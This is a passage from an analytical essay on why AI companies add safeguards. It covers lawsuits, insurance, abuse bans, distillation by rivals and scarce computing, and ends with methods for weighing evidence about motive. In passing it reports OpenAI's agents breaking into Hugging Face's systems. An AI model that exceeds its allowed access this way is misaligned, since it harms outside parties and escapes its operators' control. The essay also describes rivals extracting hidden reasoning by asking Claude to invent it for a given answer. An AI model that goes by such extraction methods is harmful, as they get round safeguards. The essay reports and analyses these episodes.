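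The Raines' lawyers set out a detailed theory of OpenAI's motives in their *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that early versions of ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI weakened its rules again in February 2025 by removing suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. After that, they allege, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

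The lawyers attribute these changes to OpenAI's wish to keep users engaged and stay ahead of Google. They also accuse unnamed investors of pushing the company to launch early. These are allegations in a document written to win a case, and OpenAI could have changed the refusal rule out of concern for users, since someone in crisis may feel abandoned when a chatbot ends the conversation. Even if the allegations are all true, they explain why OpenAI removed a safeguard in 2024 but not why it added one in 2025.

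OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It blames "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. ThePrint reported that OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In court, a company can cite every recorded referral to a helpline as evidence of care, whether or not it changed what the user did.

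Internal emails and meeting notes would be much better evidence of motive. Plaintiffs can demand them during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. They can become public at trial, but they usually stay private if the case settles.

The Raines ask for money and for a court order that would compel OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users. If a judge granted the order, the resulting safeguards would clearly be a product of legal pressure. Plaintiffs in other industries want similar orders. In a Kentucky school district's case against social media companies, lawyers sought an order requiring age verification and parental controls, according to the ABA Journal. Jurors in New Mexico had already found for the state in a child-safety case against Meta.

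Advertising a safeguard can itself create legal risk. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cited an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of OpenAI's computing on safety research, and protections that users can easily get around. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. Fear of such lawsuits may lead a company to add safeguards but say less about them, or to promise less in its safety framework.

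### The Character.AI lawsuits and the ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, some of which resemble film heroes or celebrities. In the best-known lawsuit against the company, Megan Garcia sued it and Google, its part-owner, in federal court over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, of Florida. Most of the court dates come from the blog of AI CERTs, a training company, and the dates of the ban come from Fortune (2025).

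| Date | Pressure on the company | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies | |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces new protections for minors |
| May 2025 | Judge Anne Conway refuses to dismiss the main claims | |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about children's safety | |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | |
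| 28 October 2025 | Two US senators propose banning AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Announces a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, with a limit of two hours a day until then |
| 25 November 2025 | | Deadline for the ban to take effect |
| 7 January 2026 | The parties tell five courts that they have agreed to settle | |

Character.AI gave a vague explanation for banning teenagers from chatting with its chatbots. It called the ban "the right thing to do given the questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the ban followed growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". Fortune (2026) noted that the company's changes might also protect it from further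 legal action. The settlement terms are confidential, according to the legal information page *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, so they provide no evidence of the company's motive.

Character.AI kept open-ended chat for minors for a year after Garcia sued, so her lawsuit alone did not bring about the ban. Her claim became a greater threat to the company in May 2025, when the judge let it proceed, and more families sued afterwards. By October the company faced a higher P in Hand's formula, and each further injury to a minor could have added another claim. Character.AI was also much smaller than its co-defendant, Google. A company that could not pay a large judgment might worry less about one, but Google could pay, which gave it a strong reason to press its partner to reduce the number of lawsuits.

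California's SB 243 is a serious alternative to safety policy as an explanation for safeguards on companion chatbots. Since 1 January 2026, it has required companies that offer these chatbots in California to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 teenagers could each prove an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million.

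Character.AI's deadline came 37 days before SB 243 took effect, which suggests that the law influenced the timing. The law explains less well why the company chose a ban, because companies can comply with it and still let minors chat for hours. The ban on users under 18 also was not limited to California. The company may have decided that making open-ended chat safe for teenagers would cost more than giving it up. Hand's formula would lead to the same choice if removing the feature was the cheapest way to cut the risk.

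No single pressure seems to have been necessary for the ban. Without SB 243, the company would still have faced the lawsuits, the FTC and the proposed federal ban, and without the lawsuits it would still have faced the others. The lawsuits probably added to the political pressure, since Garcia campaigned for SB 243 and she and Matthew Raine testified to the US Senate in September 2025. As in the Grok scandal, safety frameworks played no visible part in these events.

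### Why insurers have done little so far

Insurance could turn the threat of lawsuits into specific safeguards. An insurer that pays for accidents wants fewer of them, so it may charge careful clients less or refuse to cover careless ones. Insurers that cover cyberattacks often ask whether an applicant uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy it had sold to an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers learned after a ransomware attack that it had done so only in part.

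Travelers had made the safeguard a condition of cover but had relied on a form to check it. The whole market has the same weakness, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It argues that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the ways to verify safeguards that would have let insurers make clients reduce their risks, instead of only pricing those risks.

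Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions with regulators in 49 states by mid-2026. The filings seek permission to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others, but the article notes that few insurers have used the exclusions so far. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the costs could be very high.

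Some insurers do sell cover for AI, with terms that come close to requiring safeguards. According to Bloomberg Law, certain policies cover only the model and purpose that the buyer has declared. A business that switches to a newer model or uses the same one for a new purpose may lose its cover, so it has a reason to test changes first. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any large language model. Neither term requires a classifier, an access restriction or a delay, and both apply mainly to businesses that use AI. The companies that build the models face larger and less predictable claims.

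Anthropic warned in its S-1 that after a catastrophic incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. Its insurance had already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that Anthropic disclosed a demand for information from the FTC and uncapped promises to cover others' legal losses. These promises make Anthropic responsible for some lawsuits against other companies, which gives it a reason to prevent the outputs that lead to them.

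OpenAI also appears to have little insurance compared with the claims against it. A reposted news article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

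A company without insurance has a stronger reason to avoid accidents, because it pays for them itself. But no insurer inspects its work or requires safeguards before renewing a policy. For the largest harms, compulsory insurance is a standard remedy for the judgment-proof problem, since the insurer can pay when the company cannot. If Anthropic is right about the insurance industry's capacity, that remedy would stop working for the harms that safety frameworks focus on most.

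### The pattern liability would produce

Lawsuits are likely to lead to safeguards mainly where a court can link a particular product to a particular victim. Companies would protect minors first, because juries sympathise with children, and would add warnings, age checks, helpline messages and records of what the system did. They would do much less to prevent small harms to many people, or disasters whose damages they could not pay.

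Copyright may be an example. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, does not let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family of Bowen Wan, who died after allegedly following a plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, bases part of its lawsuit on this difference. OpenAI has not yet answered in court. Publishers are rich and organised plaintiffs, which could explain the firmer rule. But Hand's formula offers a more innocent explanation, because the burden of a strict rule also differs. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and a strict ban on medical advice would take something useful from most of them, while few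 users need a model to recite a copyrighted book.

If companies add safeguards to avoid lawsuits, new ones should appear when legal risk rises, such as when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, a similar company loses a large verdict, or a new law letting people sue takes effect. These safeguards should last longer than those added to protect a company's reputation, since a lawsuit can continue for years after reporters lose interest. A company might loosen them if a court ruled that a chatbot's answers were protected speech, or if Congress limited the industry's liability. It would also have less reason to extend them to countries where injured people rarely sue.

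Character.AI's ban fits this pattern well, although lawmakers were also putting pressure on the company. ChatGPT's parental controls fit it in their timing and because they share responsibility with parents. Anthropic's weapons classifiers fit poorly, because the company added them before anyone had won a judgment over a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, and because the worst attacks would cost more than any company could pay.

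Liability could explain some safeguards on a company's internal use of its models better than others. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an identifiable company that could sue, and Iowa's lawsuit already includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The risk of such suits could explain some of the controls OpenAI placed on its training and testing after the break-in. It could not easily explain Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, since nobody outside the company would have grounds to sue if it skipped the wait and nothing went wrong.

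## Abuse, copying by rivals and scarce computing capacity

Some safeguards pay for themselves even when a company faces no lawsuit, scandal or demanding customer. Scammers use up computing they may have bought with stolen cards, rivals collect a model's answers to train cheaper models, and ordinary customers can ask for more computing than a company's chips can deliver. An operations team would want to limit access in all these cases, even at a company with no safety framework.

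### How companies find and ban abusive users

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on abuse of its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that found victims through social media advertisements. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign than those of older scams. An earlier network often looked for American men in their forties with medical jobs and replied to their posts about golf. The *June 2026 Threat Report* covers a political operation that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States.

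A single request rarely reveals such a scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive. Investigators therefore have to look at what an account does over time and what it has in common with other accounts. The people behind the political operation also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed their security precautions to investigators.

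Once investigators have linked a group of accounts, the company can ban them together and warn the victims. Anthropic did this in September 2025, after it noticed a hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts as it identified them.

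Most of this work would probably continue without a framework for catastrophic risk, since romance scams fall far below the thresholds. OpenAI's work on influence operations provides a rough test. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the abilities its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. It was still exposing influence operations more than a year later, so the framework cannot be the reason that work continues.

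Safety frameworks matter more for hacking, because OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for it. OpenAI warns developers that it may temporarily cut off access to certain models if suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a set level. If a business gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may block only the suspicious user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. A framework would lead to this kind of check on the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but ordinary abuse enforcement has to cover weak models too, because a scammer doesn't need the best one.

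A company that cared only about costs would also tolerate some abuse. A scammer who pays for a subscription with his own money is profitable until somebody complains. Threat reports can't show how common this is, because companies choose which cases to publish and outsiders don't know how many cases the companies missed or ignored.

### How distillation works

Distillation can look like ordinary use. A rival sends thousands of questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also have the strong model grade the work of the rival's model, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told US senators that the volume of high-quality data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, so researchers look for ways to generate it automatically (Toner, 2026).

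Distillation can bring large gains. In a study published in July, a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a more advanced model, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it is not illegal, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models in breach of their terms of service.

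In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as repetitive prompts, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

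### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

A model's reasoning is especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model, because it shows how the model reached its answer. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before replying. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this text.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three reasons for hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users: user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. It also did not want to show users text that had not been trained this way and might be unaligned.

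The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the reasoning untrained, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI hid all of it. Raw reasoning might include a dangerous detail that the final answer leaves out, or something that would embarrass the company. Neither is likely when the model solves a geometry problem, yet OpenAI hid that reasoning too, and mathematical reasoning is among the things copiers most want. Hiding everything is simpler than deciding topic by topic, but protection against copying was probably a large part of the decision. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving that reason when it could have mentioned only safety.

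Hiding a model's reasoning slows copiers but doesn't stop them. Nolan (2025) noted that o1's step-by-step answers might be enough to help train a rival. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around hidden reasoning by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it.

### Identity checks for advanced models

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some of its advanced models through its API, the interface for developers. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said the purpose was "to mitigate unsafe use of AI" and did not mention competitors. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report from that January that Microsoft researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts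 of data through OpenAI's API.

An identity check makes mass copying more expensive. Someone who wants 24,000 verified accounts needs thousands of people willing to show their passports, and a banned user can't return just by using a new email address. But a developer wrote in *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that a copier could pay people to complete the checks or use stolen accounts. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called verification a "baby step" and told IT Brew that criminals can hijack an account after its owner has logged in.

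The features that required the check are better evidence of its purpose than the announcement. According to the forum post, they included the o3 model, summaries of its reasoning, and image generation. Checking who generates images helps against fraud, since scammers want fake photographs. Reasoning summaries add little for a scammer who already has the model's answer, but they help someone training a rival model. OpenAI therefore probably wanted to prevent both abuse and copying.

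OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks some customers for tax or registration numbers, and sometimes a selfie, without giving a reason. OpenAI also requires advertisers to verify their businesses, as any company that sells advertising might do to keep out fraudsters.

OpenAI's strictest login rule fits its framework better. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to use a hardware passkey, a physical device that proves who is logging in, to access its most advanced cybersecurity models (Forrester, *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*). OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra to be at the Critical level on the same day. Passkeys would protect every customer from stolen passwords, so requiring them only for hacking abilities suggests that OpenAI set the rule's scope because of the framework, or the worry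 behind it.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already barred use of Claude in China and some other regions, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also banned any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions.

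Anthropic's main argument was national security. It said that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the companies operate. It also argued that these companies could use distillation to advance their own AI and "compete globally" with American and allied firms. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

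Fear of copying only partly explains a ban this broad. A Chinese-owned carmaker in Germany loses access under the rule even if it has never trained a language model. National security fits the scope better, though the ban may also be broad because checking who owns a customer is much easier than checking what the customer does with the answers. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework concern what a model can do, so they are probably not the source of a rule about ownership.

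Anthropic says copiers get around regional bans by buying access from resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. It says one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. A ban on Chinese buyers therefore works only if the company can identify who is behind an account, which gives it another reason to check identities.

### Joint defences in 2026

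On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic published its accusations on 23 February. The same day, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the main copying methods in an *Issue Brief* (2026). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about copying attempts through the forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

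The forum's brief discusses safety and security but gives no commercial reason. It warns that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a distilled model may be good at writing attack code and have little or no training to refuse. The US government has made both security and commercial arguments. A White House memo in April warned that distillation undermines the American market and lets foreign developers strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that American officials estimate copying costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue.

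The safety argument is sound, but it doesn't justify rules as broad as the companies'. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. A developer that added strong safeguards to its distilled model would still break these terms if the model competed with OpenAI's. Some people also dispute that closed models are safer. An open letter from 2026, which Willison wrote about, supported distillation and argued that a few closed models create single points of failure.

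Anthropic has used one mechanism against both abuse and copying by rivals. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and that users would know when this happened. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that the technical document published with the model described another safeguard that the launch post omitted, against requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic justified this safeguard by citing the risk of speeding up AI development. WinBuzzer (2026), however, reported that the hidden changes affected suspected distillation. Anthropic apologised for the changes that week.

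Rivals that copy a model by training on its answers may train on worse ones if they don't know that the company has changed them, whereas a visible switch to another model shows them which prompts to avoid. A limit on help with AI research would also slow rivals, so Anthropic had a competitive reason for either the secret or the visible version of the safeguard.

Copying seems to have grown before the defences began to work. In a September report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese companies over five months, according to Realtid. That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies and recommended countermeasures. Anthropic later said that early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data collected by 90%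 to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it did not claim that the improvement would last.

Some of the copiers may have switched to copying other companies' models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI, whose API defences were looser. No one has published logs that would confirm this, and Moonshot has previously denied building its models by distillation. If the claims are true, one company's defences increase copying from its rivals, which gives competitors a commercial reason to build defences together.

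### Rationing scarce computing capacity

Every answer takes time on expensive chips. Suppose a company's chips can answer 30 million requests a day with its current model, and a new model needs five times as much computing per answer. The same chips could then answer only 6 million requests a day. If the company released the new model to everyone at the old price, the service would slow down or fail. To avoid this, it could raise the price, cap each user's requests, start a waiting list, or release the model to a few customers first.

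In February 2025, OpenAI said a shortage of computing capacity was why it released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Altman wrote that the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and would open the model to the $20 plan after adding tens of thousands of them the following week. The wider release began within days. Developers paid $75 per million tokens, or pieces of text, that they sent to GPT-4.5, 30 times the price for GPT-4o. OpenAI had rated the model's risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release, so the framework does not explain the staged release.

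A company short of chips will also limit products that raise no safety concerns. In March 2025, so many people used ChatGPT's new image generator, often to turn family photos into cartoons, that Altman announced temporary limits and said the company's GPUs were "melting". After its February post on distillation, Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for computing capacity from SpaceX. Announcing them together was a fairly strong sign that scarce capacity had kept the earlier limits low.

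A shortage of computing capacity is harder to detect when a company has a better-sounding reason to limit access. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that when OpenAI gave only selected partners access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it attributed the limit to a request from the Trump administration and complained that such limits keep the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. A company relieved to have fewer users would have had less reason to object. But complaining is easy, and the request could have hidden a shortage if there was one.

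Prices can help show whether a company is limiting access to a model because it lacks computing capacity. OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of its predecessor, which would be an odd choice for a company that could not meet demand. Prices can also mislead, since a company may charge more simply because customers will pay it. Stronger evidence of a shortage would be a company signing a large computing contract and opening the model soon after the new chips start work, with no new safeguard or test result in between.

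Delaying training can also free chips. Anthropic's six-week postponement would be consistent with a chip shortage if the company used the freed chips to serve paying customers and raised their usage limits during those weeks. A company worried about its next model might instead use the chips for safety research, and customers would then notice no change.

### What each reason would produce

If abuse were the main reason for a company's safeguards, they would apply to cheap and powerful models alike and depend on what an account does. They would be strictest for new or anonymous accounts and lenient with established businesses. The company would keep them as long as scammers kept trying to use its models, and would tighten them after a wave of fraud whether or not it was releasing a new model.

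Defences against copying would focus on the newest model and on the outputs most useful for training, such as reasoning, code and grading. They would cover harmless subjects like mathematics, and would depend on who the customer is as well as what they ask. A company could relax them once the model was out of date, because a rival would gain little from copying it.

If a company restricted access only because it was short of chips, it would limit usage, especially at busy hours, and ease the limits when new capacity arrived. The limits would not depend on what a request contained or who made it. The company would have no reason to interview applicants about their plans, since it could fill its places with whoever paid most or applied first.

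Some safeguards suit one reason much better than the others:

| Safeguard | Stops abuse | Hinders copying | Saves computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Hardly | Yes | No, because the model still does the reasoning |
| Ban by ownership | Partly | Yes | A little |
| Identity checks | Yes | Yes | A little, by putting some users off |
| Higher prices | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Caps on each account's use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
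| Staged release to approved organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Caps on each account's usage and staged releases to approved organisations fit all three motives (preventing abuse, preventing copying by rivals and saving scarce computing capacity) about equally well, so adopting either reveals little about a company's motive. Commentators have suggested both concern about copying and scarce capacity as reasons for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

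The terms of a limited release can be more revealing. Google's Fairwind programme, for example, bars approved organisations from reselling or sharing access to its models. A company whose only concern was a shortage of chips could sell each partner a fixed amount of computing and let the partner share it freely. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep out hackers and rivals trying to copy the models, though it would also suit a company following its safety framework.

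## Tests that tell the reasons apart

Google may have had several reasons for barring its Fairwind partners from sharing access. When reasons support the same decision, asking what the company would have done without one of them can make that reason look irrelevant even if it mattered.

### A decision with more reasons than it needs

Suppose a company adds a safeguard whenever the benefits total at least 10 points. Pleasing customers is worth 5 points, protecting the brand 3, avoiding lawsuits 4 and keeping to the safety policy 6, for a total of 18. Without the policy, the other three reasons would still total 12, so the company would add the safeguard anyway. The same is true if any other single reason is removed, even though no reason reaches 10 alone.

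The decision is overdetermined. The company would have added the safeguard even without its safety framework, so the framework pull is zero. By the same test, customers, the brand and lawsuits had no effect either. Together, though, the four reasons did matter, because the company would not have added the safeguard if all four had been absent.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit in such cases. Imagine the reasons arriving one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one reason lifts the total from below 10 to 10 or more, and that reason gets the credit. If lawsuits come first (4) and the policy second (10), the policy gets it. If customers come first (5), the brand second (8) and lawsuits third (12), lawsuits get it. Four reasons can arrive in 24 orders, and counting the credits gives the Shapley shares:

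policy = 10/24 (about 42%)

customers = 6/24 (25%)

lawsuits = 6/24 (25%)

brand = 2/24 (about 8%)

The brand pushes the total over the threshold only when it is added third, after customers and lawsuits. Customers are worth one point more than lawsuits, but the two have equal shares because each pushes the total over the threshold in the same number of orderings.

Removing only the policy would leave the safeguard exactly the same, so the policy's 42% share does not mean that the safeguard would be 42% weaker without it, or that the company would have had a 42% chance of skipping the safeguard. The shares are also a poor guide to how close the company came to a different decision. If the company needed 13 points instead of 10, the policy's share would rise only from 10/24 to 12/24, but the company would drop the safeguard without the policy, because the other reasons total 12 points.

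The example also shows how a policy with zero pull can serve as a backup. With the policy in place, the company could stop caring about customers and its brand and still have exactly 10 points. Without the policy, it needs all three other reasons, because losing even the weakest, the brand, would leave only 9. Outsiders can see the policy's effect only when another reason weakens.

Real companies do not score their reasons, and the reasons are rarely separate. Some customers may trust a company because it has a policy, so removing the policy would also reduce the customers' 5 points. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks it follows also overlap considerably in their core requirements, so one safeguard may satisfy several of them.

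### Weighing evidence from a single case

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask why a government went to war, because they cannot rerun history without one of the causes. Many use process tracing, which means looking inside a single case for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, sorted such evidence into four tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), based on how certain the evidence would be if the explanation were true and how surprising it would be if the explanation were false.

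An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing is only weak evidence for it. A safety framework cannot explain a safeguard that the company used before drafting the framework. The framework explanation passes this test for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, because the company published its plan for them seven months before switching them on. The plan also said Anthropic would vet users who needed looser settings based on their trustworthiness and whether their use was beneficial, and the published criteria did not include how much they spent. However, Anthropic called the plan non-binding, and a company with other motives could have written it.

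Smoking-gun evidence is evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. One example is an email in which a product manager complains that the team could launch without a classifier if the safety policy allowed it. People rarely write such emails and even more rarely publish them, so their absence hardly counts against the safety policy as the explanation.

A company's statement that it acted for safety is a straw in the wind, meaning evidence that is slightly more likely under one explanation than another, because a company would say this whatever its reason. Dario Amodei has himself pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about their technology's risks, given the money and power at stake, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

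Doubly decisive evidence shows whether or not a particular reason led a company to add a safeguard. Complete minutes of the meeting that approved the safeguard might do this, if the people present said what they thought.

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into arithmetic. In its odds form, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance if it is false)

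Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the policy affected a decision. If an email like the product manager's would turn up in 20% of cases where the policy mattered and 1% of cases where it did not, finding one multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 95%. Searching and finding nothing multiplies the odds by 80/99, which lowers the probability only to about 45%. The table shows the same calculation for each test, using invented figures and starting from 50%.

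| Test | Chance of the evidence if the policy mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three independent straws of the kind in the table would raise the probability from 50% to about 77%. If the three are a blog post, an interview and an essay from the same press office, they add little more than one would, and the probability should rise only to around 60%.

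The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, so two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the company's reasons. An observer who began at odds of 4 to 1 against the policy explanation would be only about 83% confident in it after reading the email.

When a company has several reasons to add a safeguard, each sufficient on its own, evidence for one reason is not evidence against another. A letter from a bank demanding the safeguard makes it more likely that customers mattered, but the safety policy may have mattered too. An observer has to examine each reason separately and look for times when the reasons conflict.

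### What each reason predicts

The most useful evidence is a detail you would expect from one reason but not the others. The table shows what a safeguard would look like if a single reason had produced it. The second row covers people at the company who worry about a danger whether or not a document requires them to.

| Reason | Scope | Timing | Exemptions | Cost | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
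| Safety framework | Abilities the framework names, in models at or near a threshold | After a test result and before release | Vetted users with a legitimate need | Whatever the threshold requires, even if sales suffer | When tests rule out the ability or the company rewrites the threshold |
| Staff and leaders' own worry | Whatever they think dangerous, named or not | When they become worried, perhaps after a rival's accident | People they trust | Can exceed any commercial gain | When the worry eases or the worried people leave |
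| Law | Places, products and companies the law covers | Just before a deadline or just after an order | Whatever the law leaves out | The least that complies | When the law changes |
| Business customers | Features a buyer can check | During contract talks or after a rival's better offer | Terms that large buyers negotiate | Small for paying users | When buyers complain |
| Reputation | What the public can see, or the newest model | Days after a scandal, or near a launch or share sale | Private and internal use | Less than the publicity is worth | When attention moves on |
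| Lawsuits | Products with identifiable victims, especially minors | After a claim, ruling or verdict | Harms nobody can trace | Less than the expected damages | When courts or legislators limit liability |
| Abuse | Cheap and powerful models alike, by account behaviour | After a wave of fraud | Established businesses | Less than the abuse costs | Rarely |
| Copying by rivals | The newest model's reasoning, code and grading | At launch or during a copying campaign | Customers unlikely to compete | Sales lost to suspected rivals | When the model is out of date |
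| Scarce computing | Every request, whatever its content | At launch and at busy hours | Whoever pays more | Sales the company could not have served anyway | When new chips arrive |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because worried people wrote the framework. They differ mainly when the framework's rules don't match the actual danger. A company that follows the text would restrict a harmless model that technically crosses a threshold and release an alarming one that doesn't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) takes the frameworks of Anthropic and other leading companies seriously but no longer literally, because he expects the companies to do the reverse. They would adjust the threshold for the harmless model and act as though the alarming one had crossed it.

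### Whether coverage follows danger or visibility

A company that cares about a danger should add protections wherever the danger exists, while one that cares about appearances can leave them out where outsiders cannot look. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons provide a test, because the company left them off in one large channel for eleven months.

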